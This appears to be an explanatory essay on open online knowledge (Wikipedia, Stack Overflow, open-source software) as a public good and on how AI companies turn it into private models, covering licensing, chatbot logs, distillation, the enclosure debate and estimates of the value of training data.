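# Open Online Knowledge as a Public Good, and Its Use in Private AI Models

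## What makes online knowledge a public good?

Open online knowledge is text, data and software that anyone may read, copy and reuse without paying. The best-known examples are Wikipedia, an encyclopaedia that volunteers have written since 2001; Stack Overflow, a site where programmers publicly answer each other's questions; and open-source software such as the Linux operating system, whose code anyone may inspect and change. AI companies train their models on this material and sell access to those models. Some observers regard this as the private capture of a shared resource, while others see it as the widest distribution the resource has ever had. Much of the economics behind this dispute predates the models and concerns two properties of goods, rivalry and excludability.

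The models at issue are mostly language models. A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes these probabilities from its weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. In training, a computer runs the model on passages from a very large collection of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain much of what was in the text, including grammar, facts, programming idioms, the usual form of an answer to a question, and occasionally a passage word for word. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its output, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. To write a reply, the model repeatedly picks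 a token and appends it to the text. It needs the weights to do this, but no longer needs the training text. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, describes the training material of the major models as roughly the entire internet, which is a fair first approximation, though developers discard much of what they collect.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival when one person's use leaves less for everyone else, as with a sandwich. A proof that the square root of two is irrational is non-rival, because a million people can learn it without using it up. The civic scholar Peter Levine quotes Thomas Jefferson's similar observation that whoever receives an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine". A good is excludable when its holder can keep out people who do not pay or lack permission. A good can have either property, both or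 neither, which gives four kinds of good.

| | Hard to exclude people | Easy to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-rival | Public good: the text of a Wikipedia article | Club good: a newspaper archive behind a subscription |
| Rival | Common-pool resource: the server capacity of a free website | Private good: a domain name, which only one owner can hold at a time |

*Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) dates the classification of goods by excludability and rivalry to the 1970s. Until then, economists had mostly divided goods into private ones, which markets could supply, and public ones, which fell to governments. Both excludability and rivalry come in degrees, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, also emphasizes. A paywall that allows five free articles a month excludes only some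 readers, and a website slows down under heavy traffic well before it fails. It is therefore safer to call Wikipedia close to a public good than to call it a pure one.

### Worth making, but who pays?

A baker should bake another loaf if the one person who eats it values it at more than it costs. Another encyclopaedia article serves all its readers at once, so their benefits add up. Paul Samuelson, the American economist whose 1954 paper founded the modern theory of public goods, turned this into a condition for supplying them efficiently:

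MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ ≥ MC

Here MBᵢ is the marginal benefit to person i, meaning what one more unit of the good is worth to that person, and MC is the marginal cost of producing that unit. Society gains from each further unit as long as the sum of the marginal benefits is at least the marginal cost. This condition describes what is worth making, but whether anybody will pay for it depends on excludability. If people can use the good just as freely without contributing, each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Economists call this free riding, and it can leave a good underfunded even when everyone wants it.

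If an article costs its author 200 to write, mostly in time, and is worth 0.50 to each of 1,000 readers, its total benefit is 500, so by Samuelson's condition somebody should write it. But no single reader would pay 200 for something worth 0.50 to them. If all 1,000 readers gave 0.20, the author would break even and each reader would still be 0.30 better off. However, a reader who contributes nothing also gets the article, provided the rest pay, so a collection runs into the free-rider problem.

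A paywall gets around this problem, but it can exclude people who would have benefited from the article. If every reader values the article at 0.50, the author can charge 0.40, collect 400 and exclude nobody. But readers differ. Suppose half of them value the article at 0.90 and half at 0.10, which leaves the total value at 500. A fee of 0.10 brings in only 100. A fee of 0.90 brings in 450 and covers the cost, but it excludes 500 people whom the author could have served at no extra cost, which loses 50 of value. In general, the fee that funds a club good also excludes people whose use would have cost nothing.

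On much of the open web, authors write without charging readers because each direct visit brings them a benefit, such as reputation or a little advertising income. If each visit is worth 0.25 to the author, 1,000 visits yield 250, which exceeds the article's cost of 200. With fewer than 800 visits, the author would do better not to write the article, even though it would still be worth 500 to its 1,000 readers wherever they read it. Because the author's reward depends on visits, it matches changes in the public's benefit only while people read the article at its source.

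### Open by choice

According to Williams, information is non-excludable because keeping people away from it is expensive. This account fits online text better than the one in *Building a common language*, a conference paper on Wikipedia and its sister projects, which defines non-excludable goods as those to which it is "virtually impossible to restrict access". That definition is too strong for online text, because the same encyclopaedia entry can sit on an open page or behind a login, and publishers sold encyclopaedias for centuries before anyone gave one away.

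Hess and Ostrom describe three ways in which a resource comes to be open to everyone: nobody has managed to claim it, a public authority has deliberately opened it, or its owner has formal rights but cannot enforce them. All three have counterparts online. Copyright protects the wording of a text but not its facts and ideas, so nobody can claim those. Wikipedia is deliberately open. Its contributors keep the copyright in what they write, but with each edit they give everyone permission to reuse it. An ordinary blogger holds full copyright in their posts, but copying a post costs almost nothing and suing over it is expensive.

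Wikipedia's share-alike licence lets anyone reuse a work on the condition that they share adapted versions on the same terms. This condition comes from the free software movement, whose General Public License allows people to run, change and pass on a program but requires them to license derived programs in the same way. Authors who choose these licences use their legal power to exclude people from a work to stop anyone else from doing so. Because the condition depends on copyright, it does not apply to uses that need no permission from the copyright holder.

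Hess and Ostrom divide ownership into five rights that different people can hold: access, extraction (taking units of the resource away), management, exclusion, and alienation (selling the rights of management and exclusion). On Wikipedia, everyone has access and extraction. Editors manage it by writing the rules and settling disputes. They can bar a vandal from editing, but neither they nor the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the servers, can withdraw permission to copy what is already published. Nobody can sell the text as exclusive property. The Foundation could still require a login to use its servers, so open access to the site depends on its decision to keep it open.

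### The text and what stands behind it

In Hess and Ostrom's table of goods, "common knowledge" is a public good, while libraries are a common-pool resource. They explain this difference by dividing information into three layers, which they call ideas, artifacts and facilities. An idea is the intangible content, such as the fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. An artifact is a particular expression of an idea, such as a book or a web page. A facility, such as a library or a data centre, stores artifacts and makes them available.

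Ideas have always been non-rival. Artifacts used to be rival, because two people cannot borrow the same copy of a book at once, but they became non-rival when they became digital. Facilities changed less, since a server can answer only so many requests a second and, like a library building, decays unless somebody pays for its upkeep. A later chapter, *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2005), adds the community of people who use, provide and govern the resource, and the rules they know and enforce, as opposed to rules that exist only in writing.

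The scarcest resource is people's time. When a Wikipedia editor spends an hour checking one suspicious edit, or a maintainer of an open-source program spends it reviewing a proposed change, that hour is not available for other edits or changes. So a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, can burden the servers and the staff who run them even though it leaves the text intact. From here on, "the commons" means the whole system, including the people and rules as well as the files.

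The "tragedy of the commons" applies to only some of these layers. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin used the phrase to describe herders with free access to a pasture, who overgraze it because each gains from one more animal and all share the damage. Reading a text doesn't use it up, so the danger to text is that too few people write it or keep it up to date. Overuse does threaten the servers and the volunteers' patience, but it isn't inevitable. As Hess and Ostrom point out, Hardin assumed a pasture open to all, and the formal models in this tradition assume users who never talk to one another. Field studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems found many groups that had agreed on limits and enforced them.

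They also describe a catch, which is that rule-making and policing are themselves public goods and open to free riding. Everyone in the group benefits from a set of rules, and from the tedious work of catching people who break them, whether or not they helped with either. An encyclopaedia needs volunteers to write it, and it needs others to spend evenings reverting vandalism for readers who will never notice.

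### Why people supply it unpaid

Wikipedia is far larger than the reasoning so far would suggest. The best-known explanation comes from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's 2002 paper *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*. Benkler set out to explain how thousands of volunteers had written Linux, an operating system good enough to compete with Microsoft's. He calls this method peer production, in which large numbers of people work on a common product without prices or managers to direct them. In return, they get the pleasure of the work, a reputation, and skills they can sell elsewhere.

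Benkler argues that motives matter less when a project can draw on many people. With 30,000 contributors instead of a few dozen, each has to give very little, so a slight motive is enough. His example is a NASA project in which volunteers marked craters on pictures of Mars. Someone with a passion for the planet might do this for fifteen minutes a week, and no employer would ever find that person. People also know their own interests and abilities better than a manager could, so they tend to choose tasks that suit them. Some misjudge themselves, so the project needs a way to catch their mistakes.

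On this account, the structure of the work sets the limits of peer production. The work must be modular, so that people can do parts of it independently, and granular, meaning that the parts can be small. The parts must also be easy to integrate, because somebody or something has to fit them together and throw out the bad ones. An encyclopaedia fits these conditions well. A reader can correct a date in half a minute, the correction depends on no other article, and the next reader can undo it.

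Reciprocity is another motive. A programmer who found the answer to a problem on a public forum may feel obliged to answer the next person's question, and a share-alike licence makes a similar obligation legally binding. Money also matters, mainly for the facilities. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) notes that Wikipedia long covered its server costs from small donations by readers. Like the author's 0.25 in the example above, these donations depend on people visiting the site, where they see the appeal for money.

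Benkler described the evidence for the optimistic account as "robust, if not quantified", but it came from projects that had succeeded. Some necessary work is neither small nor pleasant. According to Khattar and Kostakis, OpenSSL, a cryptographic library on which much of the internet relies, was supported by about $2,000 a year in donations when a serious flaw called Heartbleed was found in it in 2014, and the emergency money that followed soon stopped. This fits the theory, because auditing cryptographic code does not break down into fifteen-minute pieces and few people can do it. Volunteers supply plenty of open knowledge where the work divides easily and others can see it, but much less where the work takes rare expertise and nobody notices it until something breaks.

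Contributions are also very unequal. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes the same amount and approaches 1 when one person does everything. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) found a coefficient of 0.941 among the 6,654 people who had recorded Pashto speech for Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of voice recordings. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) studied Community Notes, where volunteers on the social network X add corrections and context to posts. It found a coefficient of about 0.68 overall, falling to about 0.5 from late 2023 as the pool of authors diversified. Both figures cover only people who contributed at least once, and would be closer to 1 if they included readers who never contribute.

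When contributions are this concentrated, the number of contributors is a poor guide to supply. A project could lose a thousand occasional contributors with little effect, yet stall after losing ten core ones. Edit counts are also limited because they do not show how people move between writing, discussion and governance. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), a study of English Wikipedia's first 25 years, therefore tracks editors across different kinds of pages as well as measuring how unequally they edit.

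### What is the free software worth?

*The Value of Open Source Software*, a January 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School and the University of Toronto, estimates how much open-source software is worth. According to The Decoder, it combines a census of the open-source code that companies build into their products with data from the firm BuiltWith on the code that consumers meet directly on company websites. The paper estimates that rewriting every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion. If each company had to write for itself every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. Global spending on software was about $3.4 trillion in 2020, so the paper concludes, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that firms would have to spend 3.5 times what they do now if open-source software did not exist.

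The $8.8 trillion measures the duplicated effort that sharing avoids, and it is probably much too high as an estimate of what society would lose without the software. In the article example, the $4.15 billion corresponds to the 200 that the article cost to write. The $8.8 trillion corresponds to the 200,000 it would cost if each of the 1,000 readers had to write a separate copy, not to the 500 that the article was worth to them. No reader would write a copy for a benefit of 0.50, and few companies would rebuild Linux for themselves. Many would do without, or buy from a vendor that had written the program once and sold it many times. The estimate does leave some things out, including individuals' own use of the software.

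In *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*, the open-source advocate Chad Whitacre (2024) wrote that the study "seems fundamentally flawed to me" and noted that its sponsor, the Linux Foundation, promotes open-source software. The $4.15 billion estimate is more reliable, but it too is a one-off cost and is little guide to the cost of the years of maintenance that follow. The benefit to users almost certainly exceeds the cost of writing the software by a large factor, but nobody has yet shown how large.

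### The official meaning of "digital public good"

In development policy, "digital public good" has its own meaning. The governments of Norway and Sierra Leone, together with UNICEF and an Indian think tank, set up the UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance in 2019. The Alliance applies the term to open software, standards, data, AI systems and content collections that comply with privacy and other laws, do no harm, and help achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This definition draws on the economists' concept but adds conditions that are not part of it. The Alliance assesses candidates against nine indicators, including an approved open licence, clear ownership, adequate documentation and independence from closed components.

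The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025) certified Wikipedia as open content on 31 January 2025. Later that year it also certified Wikidata, the Wikimedia projects' database of structured facts. The Wikimedia Foundation joined the alliance in May 2026 (Digital Public Goods Alliance, 2026). The alliance's public registry has since grown to 257 entries (Digital Public Goods Alliance, *About Digital Public Goods*).

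A good can meet either definition without meeting the other. A freely licensed archive of chess jokes is a public good in the economic sense, but it would probably fail the official test because it has no bearing on development. Certification also doesn't secure the resources needed to maintain a good. Under the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard*, reviewers assess only the design of the core product, and meeting the nine indicators doesn't bring in money for servers or time from volunteers. Khattar and Kostakis write that digital public goods are supposed to be protected from capture by commercial users. That is a reasonable policy goal, but the certificate doesn't provide this protection.

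The gap is widest for AI models. Some companies publish a model's weights for anyone to download. An economist would place such weights near the public-good corner of the table, since copies are non-rival and the company cannot recall them after release. For an AI system to qualify, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) also requires its developers to release their full training data under an open licence, a rule it planned to review in the second half of 2026. When Stinckwich and colleagues published their report in 2026, no AI system had yet been formally recognised.

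## How does training on free knowledge create a private good?

A company that copies all of Wikipedia to train a model leaves Wikipedia free to every reader and every competing company. Williams, who thinks AI may be starting a new enclosure of the commons, concedes that "in a limited view, the existing commons are left untouched". Whatever becomes private must therefore be something the company makes from its copy, or something that people would once have added to the commons and now give to the company. Both happen, at different points between copying a web page and selling a model's reply.

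### From the page to the paid reply

Developers first collect web pages with their own crawlers or download them from Common Crawl, a public archive that many of them share. They then remove duplicates and junk, and decide how often to use text from each source in training. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the raw archives totaled tens of terabytes, according to the online magazine Bot Populi, and the final mixture combined filtered web pages with books and Wikipedia. Training turns such a mixture into weights. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, sells access to the replies and logs what users type.

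| Step | What it yields | Is it rival? | Whom can the holder exclude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | A copy of public pages | No, though crawling takes up the source's server capacity | Nobody, since others can make the same copy |
| Filter | A cleaned and weighted dataset | No | All outsiders, while the dataset stays secret |
| Train | Weights, at the price of chips and electricity | The chips and electricity are | Anyone who cannot afford the computing |
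| Hold the weights | A file that can run the model | No | All outsiders, until a release or a leak |
| Sell access | Replies | Partly, since each reply takes up chip time | Anyone without an account or a subscription |
| Log the use | Interaction data | No | All outsiders, though users can keep their own conversations |

The crawled pages are worth little as private property, because a competitor can collect them too. A company can start excluding others once it has filtered the pages into a dataset, and exclusion becomes valuable once it has trained the weights. The weights are as non-rival as an encyclopaedia article, so a company that sells access to them is providing a club good. Serving one more reader of a paywalled newspaper archive costs almost nothing, but every reply from a model uses chip time, so part of the price covers a real cost. Only the rest of the price excludes people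 who would have paid the cost of their own use.

Copyright contributes little to this control because it protects expression, not systems or methods. In *Baker v. Selden*, a nineteenth-century case, the US Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system gave no exclusive right to the system. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, argues that model weights are like the bookkeeping system, because they make a model work and nobody can read them as expression. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, likewise conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable. Companies keep control by withholding the files. They treat their datasets and models as trade secrets, and customers can use a model only through a service that the company runs.

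### Why share-alike did not follow the text

The share-alike condition in Wikipedia's licence does not extend to the weights of a model trained on Wikipedia, so the model need not be open. There are several reasons for this, any one of which can be enough.

The condition does not apply to uses that need no permission, and Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the licence, says that training can be such a use. The European Union has copyright exceptions for text and data mining, and American developers rely on fair use, though courts are still deciding how it applies to training. Even when a developer needs permission, the condition applies only if someone shares the work or an adaptation publicly, and a company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers has not shared them.

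Even if a developer published a model's weights, share-alike terms would apply to them only if they counted as "adapted material", a concept that fits a translated article much better than a file of numbers. A model can memorise passages, but Creative Commons notes that the only way to detect this at present is to find output that closely resembles the original. Kacper Szkalej and Martin Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam examined these problems in a study for the think tank Open Future. Open Future's summary, *The Impact of Share Alike/CopyLeft Licensing on Generative AI*, calls share-alike licences "largely ineffective" when developers use the licensed material for training.

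Stricter licences don't help. According to Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025), an author who chooses one may prevent translations without stopping AI training. Szkalej and Senftleben's *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* describes an alternative in which authors formally reserve their rights, as EU law allows, and then license training on the condition that developers pass share-alike terms on to everyone who receives the model or generates output with it. This would require an unbroken chain of contracts from the developer to the last user, and it wouldn't work in countries that permit training even when authors reserve their rights.

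The legal uncertainty most affects developers who try to comply. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 2,657 biomedical articles, of which 1,226 had share-alike, non-commercial or other restrictive terms, or stated no licence. It seemed unclear whether anyone may openly license weights trained on such articles, so the developer kept that model private. Share-alike terms, which are meant to keep derived works open, therefore helped to keep this model closed. The developer instead released a model fine-tuned only on the other 1,431 articles.

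### Questions that no longer reach the public

Private control grows through the use of chatbots as well as through training on old text. In 2019, a programmer who was stuck might have posted the problem on Stack Overflow, where the question, the wrong answers and the eventual fix became available to everyone, including every company that trained a model. When a programmer asks a chatbot today, the same material stays in the provider's logs. These logs can be more detailed than the forum was, because a coding agent, which runs commands and edits files itself, records what it tried and often whether the program then worked.

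Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that posting on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT appeared. They argue that this shift can weaken competition, because ChatGPT's provider learns from its users' questions and corrections while its rivals have less new open data to learn from. A better model then attracts more users, who provide more data, so an early lead can grow until the market is locked in. By this reasoning, an open archive also protected competition, because a newcomer could learn from the same public questions as the leader.

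They also write that interaction data "belong to the owners" of the models, which is roughly right economically but overstates the owners' legal rights. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the terms of 86 AI products, collected between January and May 2025. In 73 (84.9%), users granted the provider a non-exclusive licence to whatever they submitted, so they could still publish the same material elsewhere. Only one set of terms could be read as claiming ownership. Just 5 of the 73 licences confined the provider to serving the user who had submitted the material, while 35 also let it serve other users, 22 covered any business activity and 10 had no limit. More than half were irrevocable. Users can therefore keep and publish their own conversations, but only the provider has the full collection.

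Business contracts can go further. *Shadow Derivatives* gives the example of a bank that licenses a fraud-detection system and improves it with its own transaction records and corrections. The bank owns the replies it receives, but the contract assigns all improvements to the vendor, which can then sell the better system to the bank's competitors. *Shadow Derivatives* argues that customers cannot inspect what a model has learned from them, so they cannot put a price on it when they sign. This is its reply to the usual defence of freedom of contract, that a bank has lawyers and could refuse. The pricing problem is a reason for courts to look closely at such clauses, though customers also get a better service from what the vendor learned from others.

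The logs are private, but it is much less certain that they entrench early leaders. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured posts on a forum, not how much a provider's model improves with each additional user, so the lock-in is an inference. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* calls fears of data-driven monopoly in generative AI "unjustified and overstated". Competitors also have another way to acquire what the leader's model has learned, which weakens the inference.

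### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to an existing model and trains a new one on the replies. The new model picks up some of the old one's abilities, and the developer doesn't need access to the old model's weights or logs. Providers try to prevent this through their terms of use. OpenAI's consumer terms, for instance, forbid customers to use output to develop competing models. Henderson and Lemley remark that companies that trained on content scraped from others now want to stop anyone from doing the same to them. Several of these companies disclaim ownership of the output, or assign it to the user, but forbid the user to compete with them by using it.

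Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce such bans. If the output has no copyright, the provider must rely mainly on contract, which normally wouldn't bind someone who simply finds chatbot replies on a public website and never agreed to the terms. American courts also disagree about whether a contract may restore control over material that copyright law deliberately leaves free. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, companies had enforced these terms by suspending some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction.

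The dispute has since sharpened. Variant's *License to Distill* quotes Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the capabilities of its Claude models. If distillation works on that scale, excluding competitors is harder than the secrecy of the weights suggests, because every reply a company sells reveals a little of the capabilities it is trying to protect. Distillation would also weaken the lock-in argument, although a rival that learns this way still depends on the leader to produce a model worth copying.

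### Is this enclosure?

Between roughly 1600 and 1800, English landowners fenced off common land, and villagers lost their rights to graze animals and gather firewood there. This was known as enclosure. In *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain*, the legal scholar James Boyle (2003) applied the term to intellectual property. He argued that governments were extending property rights over the "intangible commons of the mind", things that people had regarded as common property or as impossible to own. Patents on parts of the human genome were one example. Boyle objected that these new rights stopped people from using what had been free, not that it was being overused.

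By that standard, training encloses very little, because nobody has lost the right to read Wikipedia, copy it or train another model on it. Boyle objected to the expansion of copyright and patents, whereas AI developers rely on the limits of copyright when they collect text and on secrecy and contracts when they sell the result. The closest parallel to Boyle's second enclosure is companies' use of contracts to seek exclusive control over functional knowledge that copyright law leaves unowned.

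Williams accepts that the mechanics differ and rests the charge of enclosure on two other grounds. One is that companies are turning common wealth into private gain on an enormous scale and without consent. A film about Sherlock Holmes also profits from the commons, but its producer could at least consult the author's estate, while nobody can consult everyone who has written on the internet. Williams considers the reply that AI companies give something back, much as a fertiliser company sells farmers a product that raises their yields, and answers that scholarship is mostly not done for profit, while AI companies hope to make fortunes. This identifies a difference in motive and perhaps an unfair division of the gains, but it doesn't establish a loss, since the fertiliser company's profits don't make a farmer with a better harvest any poorer.

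The other, more serious ground is that enclosure destroyed the villagers' way of life as well as transferring their land. Williams argues that AI could do the same to the communities that write, review and maintain shared knowledge. People would then lose something they now have, even if every existing page stayed online. Finding out whether this is happening requires evidence of what contributors do, because the resemblance to English pastures can't show it.

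### Is nothing taken?

Others think training takes nothing from the public good. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, describes training as learning from existing works and warns against letting rightsholders restrict it. A tutor who studies Wikipedia and charges for lessons takes nothing from it, and on this view neither does a company that trains a model on it. The model may also bring the knowledge to people who could not have used the original. In *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) are mostly worried about AI's effects, but they expect it to help translate open collections and make them accessible to wider audiences.

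This is correct about existing text but leaves out the text that people have yet to write. The author in the earlier example needed at least 800 visits to make an article worth writing. If a model answers 300 of the 1,000 readers, only 700 visits remain, and the author has no reason to write the next article, even though the last one is unchanged. Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) makes a similar objection to analyses that count what society gains from AI but not what it loses when the sources weaken. The comparison with a tutor also fails on scale, since no tutor can take away a large part of an encyclopaedia's readership.

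The loss is not certain. The readers in the example might get an equally good answer from the model without the new article, and some authors write for reasons unrelated to visits. But the fact that readers can still open the old page is no evidence about whether anyone will write the next one.

### Subsidised club goods

Nicholas Vincent, a researcher on data and AI, and David Pham propose a middle position in their 2026 essay *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*. They call the present situation a "quasi-enclosure", a term from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. Providers restrict access to the data they collect, but for now the public still gets value back through cheap or free models. Someone who fixes a bug with a coding agent may help the next user with the same bug through the provider's next round of training, without either of them knowing it.

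Their model has four quantities. Contribution energy, E, is the effort people have available for knowledge work. This effort produces a dataset of records, D, which developers use to train models of quality M. The use of those models then raises or lowers E. The commons share, C, is the proportion of records that become public. Combining high or low E with high or low C gives four extreme outcomes.

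| | Few records are public (low C) | Most records are public (high C) |
|---|---|---|
| Little energy (low E) | Skills atrophy, and AI relies on narrow pools of paid labellers | People lose skills, and the commons sputters on |
| Much energy (high E) | People can do more, but private organisations control the data | People can do more, and their output accumulates as a public good |

Vincent and Pham think that models are clearly improving and that energy may be rising too, but that the commons share is low. Under these conditions, people can produce more knowledge while adding less to the public record. Suppose a community used to produce 100 useful records a year and published 90 of them. With AI it produces 200 but publishes only 30%, which is 60. The public record now grows a third more slowly than before, and at that share the community would have to produce 300 records to publish 90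 again. So a boom in software written with AI can coincide with slower growth in the public archive.

People may hardly miss the archive while access to AI models stays cheap, and Vincent and Pham accept that the present arrangement probably provides more utility to more people than the old one did. But they worry that it can end at any time. A provider could raise its prices, withdraw the service or redirect it to other customers. They imagine a company that replaces a $200-a-month consumer plan with $100,000 packages for managers who want to replace their workers. Nobody can restrict a public archive this way, because other people already have copies. But if contributors have left in the meantime, people who return to the archive will find it out of date.

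This account fits the steps from web page to paid reply better than the other two. It places the exclusion where it occurs, in the weights and the logs, without suggesting that anybody has lost Wikipedia. Its evidence is uneven, however. Vincent and Pham's case that energy is rising rests largely on the impression that people are shipping more products with AI tools. How precarious the arrangement is also depends on whether customers have alternatives, because a company can move to $100,000 packages only if they don't.

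### What open-weight models give back

Open-weight models are the main such alternative, and they show that training on the commons need not produce a private good. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer rely on secrecy to protect them. It can't recall the copies or raise their price, and it doesn't see what people ask when they run the model on their own machines. It may also be unable to enforce the conditions in its licence, since weights are unlikely to be copyrightable, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also observes.

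The developer of the biomedical model described above, for example, started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which the Chinese company Alibaba had published under a permissive licence. The developer could therefore adapt it and release the result without asking Alibaba. However, people with rights in the training data may still assert them against a model whose weights are free to download.

Companies usually withhold what others would need to make the model themselves. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that researchers often receive "only the finished artifact", without the training data, the decisions about which data to keep, or the details of the later training on human ratings. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore distinguishes open weights from open-source AI. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to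 AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) explains that its definition of open-source AI also requires the training code and, where possible, the data. Even with all of these, retraining a large model can be too expensive to attempt, as Stinckwich and colleagues point out.

An open-weight model is a public good that the public cannot easily maintain. Unlike an encyclopaedia, it has no small, separate parts that readers can correct, and its knowledge stops at the date of its training data. People can fine-tune their own copies, but most must wait for a company to publish a substantially better model, and a company that has published one model is not obliged to publish the next.

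People who download an open-weight model also need hardware to run it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 4 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. One with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes and needs many data-centre chips, so most people will use the largest open-weight models through a paid host. Paid access is still a club good, but any host can offer the same file, and competition should keep the price closer to the cost of computing than a sole owner would.

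Open weights do much less to stop public questions from disappearing. When a programmer consults a model, the exchange stays on the programmer's laptop or with the company hosting the model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* reports that even the developers of open models struggle to collect usage data from the companies that run them. In Vincent and Pham's terms, publishing the weights gives everyone the model but does not change the commons share. They compare two models of identical quality, one that deposits its transcripts in a public pool and one that sends them to a private laboratory. Both would serve today's users equally well, but only the first would leave a record that anyone else could build on.

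## How much of a model's value comes from open knowledge?

People who argue that AI companies owe something to the commons often begin with how much of a model's value comes from it. There are at least four ways to measure this contribution, and the same text can score high on one and zero on another.

| Measure | What it asks | For openly licensed text |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | What would it cost to have people write it again? | High, because volunteers gave a great deal of time |
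| Removal loss | How much worse is the model without it? | Depends on what else is in the training data |
| Market price | What does a buyer pay for it? | Usually nothing, since anyone may take a copy |
| Profit share | How much of the developer's profit goes to the people who wrote it? | Nothing, unless a law or a contract provides for it |

A price of zero doesn't mean that the text is useless, and a high replacement cost doesn't mean that a model needs it.

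### Paying people to write it again

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives the best-known figure, an estimate of the replacement cost of the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Most developers disclose how much text they used but not which text, so Kandpal and Raffel counted words and ignored quality. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time for thinking, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. That comes to about 0.21 cents a word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

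They then compared this sum with the cost of training each model, which covers chips, electricity and, for some models, the researchers' salaries. The sum was at least ten times the training cost in every case. Their abstract gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times, but their figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000 times. The sum would exceed a tenth of annual revenue for eight of ten recent developers, and all of it for three.

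These assumptions are deliberately low. By the same rule, writing the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million, almost 400 times as much. The rule also implies that Kandpal and Raffel wrote their paper in about two hours, and they admit it took considerably longer. The true cost of having people write all those words again would almost certainly be higher.

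But a developer who had to pay would buy far fewer words. Kandpal and Raffel cite research showing that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss in quality, which alone could cut the bill by about three quarters. The ratio also depends on things unrelated to the text. If training became half as expensive, the ratio would double, and DeepSeek-V3's ratio is so high partly because its training was cheap. The estimate also covers all the training data, most of which comes from ordinary copyrighted web pages, and gives no separate figure for open knowledge.

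Williams cites this estimate as evidence that the training materials "are responsible for most of the value of the models" and calls the work inside the AI companies incidental by comparison. The estimate can't support that conclusion, because it measures what replacing the text would cost, not how much the text adds to a model's value. Paying people to write out every telephone directory again would also be expensive, but a model would hardly be worse without them. The $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software has the same weakness. Kandpal and Raffel chose replacement cost to estimate what writers might be owed for their labour, and it suits that question much better.

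### Taking sources out

To measure removal loss, researchers train two models in the same way, leave one source out of the second model's data, and compare their scores. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 1.5 billion weights. They started with a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. These sites, mostly news, science and health, made up 8% of the text. The average score on ten general tests was 42.5% with them and 42.8% without them. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6%.

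The likely reason is that the same facts appear elsewhere. Before the removal, 0.354% of the documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page, and 0.267% still did afterwards, often because other sites had republished the article. The losses were larger where there were fewer substitutes. Models trained without the blocked sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead them. Adding the blocked medical sites back improved medical knowledge.

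Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little in such experiments. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 versions of the training data, including some without code or without Reddit posts. They repeated each run with different random starting weights and a different order of documents. For some versions, the standard deviation across repeats was as much as two percentage points on most tests. Fan and colleagues' general scores are therefore consistent with either no effect or a small loss.

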